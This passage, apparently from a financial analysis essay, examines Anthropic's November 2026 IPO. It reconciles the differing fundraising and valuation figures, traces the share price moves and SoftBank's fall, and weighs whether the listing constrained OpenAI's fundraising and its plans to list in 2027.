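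The September interview adds little to this estimate. Anthropic began trading 24 days after publishing its S-1. At that pace, OpenAI would have had to publish its own S-1 almost immediately to list before Anthropic, which people expected to go public in October. Altman had probably already given up most of his chance to be first by the time he ruled out a 2026 listing.

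## Anthropic's listing and what it did to OpenAI's options

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq shortly before noon on 19 November 2026. They opened at $111.50, 34 per cent above the $83 offer price. Unofficial trading before the listing had pointed to a 27 per cent gain, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares then fell to around $97 within about half an hour and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Investors who received shares in the IPO ended the day up 17 per cent, while those who bought at the first trade were down 13 per cent.

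On 24 November, the fourth day of trading, the shares fell below the offer price for the first time, dropping as low as $75.61 before closing at $81.91 (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*). They recovered quickly, passing $110 on 1 December and closing at $121.04 on 3 December, a figure that AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026) also gives. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives that day's close as $119.68, but it was published three hours before the market closed, so $119.68 must be an earlier price.

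### Four totals for one sale

News reports gave four different totals for the money raised. All four are correct, but they count different things. The share numbers come from Anthropic's announcement of 20 November:

| Total | What it includes | Shares sold at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| $81.3 billion | The basic public offering | 980 million |
| $93.5 billion | The public offering with the underwriters' option | 1,127 million |
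| $107.3 billion | The basic offering and the private placement with suppliers | 1,293 million |
| $119.5 billion | Everything | 1,440 million |

The $107.3 billion figure dates from before the underwriters used their option, though people kept quoting it afterwards. It is a poor figure to compare with SpaceX's IPO because it includes a placement and SpaceX's total does not. With the underwriters' options included for both companies, Anthropic's IPO raised $93.5 billion and SpaceX's raised $85.7 billion, a lead of 9 per cent. Using $107.3 billion would make the lead look like 25 per cent.

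Anthropic received $117.6 billion of the $119.5 billion, before fees. The other $2 billion or so went to existing shareholders, who sold 23.6 million of the shares. Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold about $280 million of stock, according to CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026).

The underwriters' option also affected trading the following week. Banks usually sell about 15 per cent more shares in an IPO than the company has supplied, so they owe investors the extra shares. If the price falls below the offer price, they can buy those shares on the market, which helps to support the price. If it rises, they use their option to get the shares from the company. Anthropic's underwriters had used the whole option by 20 November, so they no longer had this reason to buy when the shares fell below $83 four days later.

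### How much the company was worth

Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at the offer price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The shares rose 17 per cent on their first day, but Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) reported a value of $1.3 trillion. The second figure is lower because it counts only existing shares, while the first is fully diluted.

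About 13.4 billion shares existed after the IPO, and the $1.5 trillion figure implies about 18.1 billion. Each price therefore gives two values:

| | Share price | Existing shares only | Fully diluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $1.11 trillion | $1.50 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $1.49 trillion | $2.02 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.30 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
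| Close, 24 November | $81.91 | $1.10 trillion | $1.48 trillion |
| Close, 3 December | $121.04 | $1.62 trillion | $2.19 trillion |

Comparing a figure in one column with a figure in the other can make a gain look like a loss. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) compares the $1.3 trillion at the first close with the $2 trillion originally anticipated, which suggests a shortfall of 35 per cent. If the $2 trillion was a fully diluted figure, as such forecasts usually are, the shortfall on the same basis was only 12 per cent.

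Even on a consistent count, the offer price was a quarter below what people had expected in October. By early November some investors had already cut their estimate from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026). AI shares had fallen sharply, with Nvidia down 21 per cent in a month. Anthropic then proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, or about $1.27 trillion to $1.41 trillion fully diluted. The final price of $83 was above that range, which investors could not have counted on a week before the listing.

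An offer price of about $110 would have valued Anthropic at $2 trillion. The shares traded above that for a few minutes on the first day and again from 1 December, so the October forecasts were not absurd. If Anthropic had sold all its new shares at $110, it would have raised about $38 billion more. But it might not have found enough buyers at that price, and those who bought would have lost a quarter of their money by 24 November. Estimates of the company's value also varied enormously. Constantin notes that in October the research firm New Constructs said Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion.

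### What moved the shares

Anthropic listed in a bad week for AI shares. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that worries about AI pushed the main American share indexes to seven-month lows on 19 November. The Nasdaq Composite had risen more than 1 per cent earlier in the day but finished 2.3 per cent down. Investors were uneasy about the debt that companies were taking on to build data centres. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned over a scandal the week before, and politicians who had campaigned against data centres were about to take control of Congress. Anthropic's shares still closed 17 per cent above the offer price.

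The fall on 24 November is harder to blame on the market, because other AI shares had rallied the day before and Anthropic's had not. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause. The technology analyst Dan Ives thought investors were taking on risk in "other names", which would mean that some of the first week's buyers had switched to other shares. Another analyst, quoted in Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026), called the fall "the real price discovery". Price discovery is the process by which buyers and sellers settle on what a share is worth. If that process was under way, it was far from finished, because the shares rose 48 per cent over the next six trading days.

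The recovery was also mostly specific to Anthropic. On 30 November its shares gained 15.86 per cent while the Nasdaq Composite gained 1.45 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Subtracting the index's gain from Anthropic's, a crude way to remove the market's influence, leaves about 14 percentage points.

There were several possible explanations. Funds that track MSCI's indexes had to buy the shares around that day's close. The brokers Canaccord Genuity, Wedbush and William Blair had recommended the shares, with price targets as high as $135, and none of them had an underwriting fee from the IPO that might bias its view. CFi.CN also credits a new safety framework from Dario Amodei. Pejic points to the MSCI purchases and to news that Anthropic's models might have broken some quantum-encryption standards. These events came within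 a few days of each other, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Purchases by index funds are weak evidence of how investors judge the business, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole gain to confidence in AI companies.

By 3 December the shares had traded for only ten days, and they often moved by 8 per cent or more in a day. If 8 per cent is a typical daily move and each day is independent, chance alone will typically move the price by about 25 per cent over ten days. Investors might reasonably require a return of 12 per cent a year, which is about half of 1 per cent over the same period. Nobody can tell from prices this noisy whether $83 was too low, let alone whether Anthropic was wise to list before OpenAI. The IPO had also put only about 8 per cent of the company's existing shares on the market, so the price reflected the opinions of whoever traded that small part.

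### OpenAI's fundraising and its plans for 2027

The clearest setback to OpenAI's valuation came before Anthropic listed. On 23 October, *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback* (Young, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had lowered its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Anthropic published its S-1 three days later. OpenAI had the first part of the funding almost two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading.

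The prospect of Anthropic's listing could still have weakened OpenAI's position, because an investor negotiating in October knew that Anthropic's shares would probably go on sale within weeks and could threaten to wait for them. But the fall in AI shares is enough to explain OpenAI's lower price. The reported cut was 11 per cent, much less than the fall in Nvidia's shares or in expectations for Anthropic. Private prices tend to move less than public ones, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI was more resilient.

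OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, also denied a cut. She said on television that the higher figure had started with a media report and had never come from OpenAI. She compared the new price with March's instead, and called it almost 50 per cent higher. That comparison is fair, although Ehsan treats the increase with caution because the $1.25 trillion excludes the new money. The $852 billion from March included the money raised then, so it is the right starting point for calculating the gain on an existing share, which was about 47 per cent.

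Friar said the business had grown 70 per cent in the third quarter but gave no revenue in dollars. Newspapers soon reported that revenue had grown by nearly 50 per cent. The two figures may measure different things, such as the rate of sales in the quarter's last month and total sales for the quarter. OpenAI's investors were reacting to its growth and losses that month as well as to anything Anthropic did.

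Private sales of OpenAI's existing shares are a more direct guide to its value than another company's share price, but they happen irregularly, and the few buyers and sellers often know different things about OpenAI. Buyers also already preferred Anthropic's shares to OpenAI's in June, long before the listing. A discount on OpenAI's shares in December would therefore show an effect of the listing only if it had grown since June by more than the market and OpenAI's results could explain.

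OpenAI's statements about its own IPO changed very little. In August, Friar told staff that the company was aiming for 2027, could list sooner if growth stayed strong, and was "running its own race" (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO*). In September, Altman ruled out listing in 2026. On 4 November, Greg Brockman said that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027, which is not a commitment to list that year (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's debut, Stan was still reporting a plan for 2027. The debut did not immediately lead OpenAI to hurry or pull back, though a company could hardly change its timetable overnight.

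Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* that people who knew of the autumn funding round had described it as an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO. This suggests that OpenAI meant to list eventually and had not raised the money out of desperation, although OpenAI's backers had an obvious interest in describing it that way.

### SoftBank's fall

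SoftBank owns about 13 per cent of OpenAI and is publicly traded, so investors sometimes use its shares as a rough substitute for OpenAI's. On 20 November, SoftBank's shares fell 14.48 per cent in Tokyo, their worst day since August 2024, according to International Business Times' *SoftBank Loses 14.5% In Worst Day Since 2024* (2026). The fall alone does not show that Anthropic's listing made OpenAI less valuable.

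But markets fell across Asia that day. EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026) reports that Japan's Nikkei 225 was down as much as 4.85 per cent and South Korea's Kospi 4.5 per cent. SoftBank fell as much as 16.58 per cent. Its shares tend to move more than the market. If they normally move twice as much as the Nikkei, the index's fall explains almost 10 percentage points of that loss and leaves about 7 unexplained. SoftBank's other AI investments were probably losing value too.

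If investors value OpenAI by comparison with Anthropic, Anthropic's 17 per cent gain should have helped SoftBank. SoftBank may have fallen anyway because investors had expected a larger gain. Unofficial trading had pointed to a price of about $105, and the shares closed 8 per cent below that. Hiroyuki Ueno, chief strategist at Sumitomo Mitsui Trust Asset Management, similarly said that early optimism that the listing would support AI shares weakened once Anthropic gave up its opening gains. So the listing may have contributed to SoftBank's fall, but mainly by failing to lift a market where investors were already nervous.

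A better test would compare SoftBank's shares with similar Japanese shares on several days when Anthropic's stock moved sharply, including 30 November, because one very bad day for the whole region isn't enough to tell the two companies' fortunes apart.

Two days before the fall, SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, said he had met Anthropic about investing but held back because SoftBank had already committed itself to OpenAI. He called this "one of my mistakes". The remark was embarrassing for OpenAI, but Son was regretting a missed investment in Anthropic and did not say that OpenAI was a bad one.

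SoftBank's share price could also affect OpenAI's access to private money, which OpenAI relies on for as long as it puts off an IPO. SoftBank sold bonds to pay for its latest $10 billion investment in OpenAI, and in August it had borrowed another $10 billion against its OpenAI shares. If SoftBank's own shares stay low, or lenders become less confident about OpenAI's value, it will find such borrowing harder and more expensive, and OpenAI could lose some of that funding.

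### Whether the listing narrowed OpenAI's path

Pejic made the strongest claim about the effect on OpenAI, writing in Fortune on 4 December that the listing had turned AI into a race between Anthropic and Google. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Better models require enormous spending, so a company with easier access to money can build better ones.
2. Anthropic can now raise money from the public, and OpenAI can't.
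3. A wild, lasting rally in Anthropic's shares would have shown that investors were excited enough to buy a second, riskier AI company.
4. The rally was not like that, so investors have a more cautious price to compare OpenAI with.
5. OpenAI, with its heavier losses, is therefore caught in the down-round trap.

The second step is true, and it could matter a great deal if private investors lose interest. The third and fourth depend heavily on which day's share price is used. On 24 November Anthropic's IPO did look like a warning to OpenAI. By the evening before Pejic's article came out, the shares were 46 per cent above the offer price. Pejic wrote that the listing had not shot "through the roof", but a gain that large in ten trading days is fairly close to a wild rally for the largest IPO in history, although it was too early to know whether it would last.

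Pejic also compared Anthropic's listing with the best outcome OpenAI could have hoped for, a frenzy for AI shares. An ordinary success does leave OpenAI with fewer options than a frenzy would have. But Anthropic's listing probably left OpenAI with more options than it would have had if Anthropic had stayed private or its IPO had failed. In the first case, OpenAI would have had to be the first frontier AI company to ask the public for tens of billions of dollars, with much larger losses than Anthropic's and no proof that enough buyers existed. In the second, OpenAI might have had to postpone its own IPO for years.

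Several of the obstacles Pejic describes would exist without the listing, though it may have made them easier to see. Higher interest rates make future profits worth less today. If investors require a return of 14 per cent a year instead of 12, a dollar of profit three years away loses about 5 per cent of its present value, and a dollar five years away loses more than 8 per cent. OpenAI expects to break even later than Anthropic, so higher rates should hurt it more, whichever company lists first. The political reaction against AI affects both companies. Google's advantages, including its own chips and its huge number of users, predate the listing. Pejic calls OpenAI's biggest problems "self-made", blaming them on its decision to put consumers ahead of businesses.

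Others expected the listing to affect the whole industry. Two days before the debut, Matthew Kennedy of Renaissance Capital called it a coming "turning point for the AI sector" in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff this week* (2026), but didn't say whether the change would be for better or worse. He thought it would also affect companies outside AI, especially those planning IPOs. Bob O'Donnell, chief analyst at TECHnalysis Research, was more positive and called the launch a "critical step in reassuring the market", though only a beginning.

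Altman told Semafor that week that demand for AI shares far outstripped supply. This was partly a sales pitch, since OpenAI hopes to sell such shares itself. His claim fit the IPO, in which investors had ordered nearly seven times the shares available at $83, but it was much less convincing the following Tuesday, when anyone could buy the shares for less. OpenAI needs to know how much demand remains at a price it would accept, and it can't learn that from IPO orders for another company's shares.

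OpenAI can learn more from what happened after the IPO. Anthropic's bankers set the offer price above their range, and the first buyers on the market paid a third more than that. Four trading days later, the shares were below the offer price without any clear bad news. If OpenAI's bankers see similarly large orders, they will have reason not to trust those orders completely. OpenAI could set a lower price or choose more buyers who are likely to keep their shares. It can also plan around the dates when index funds buy and when existing shareholders become free to sell.

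If OpenAI lists in the middle of 2027, it will have seen at least one set of full-year accounts from Anthropic and how investors reacted to them. Good results would make it easier to argue that frontier AI companies can become profitable. Disappointing results would probably lower the price OpenAI could get, but OpenAI would know that before setting its price and could still wait if private investors were willing to keep funding it.
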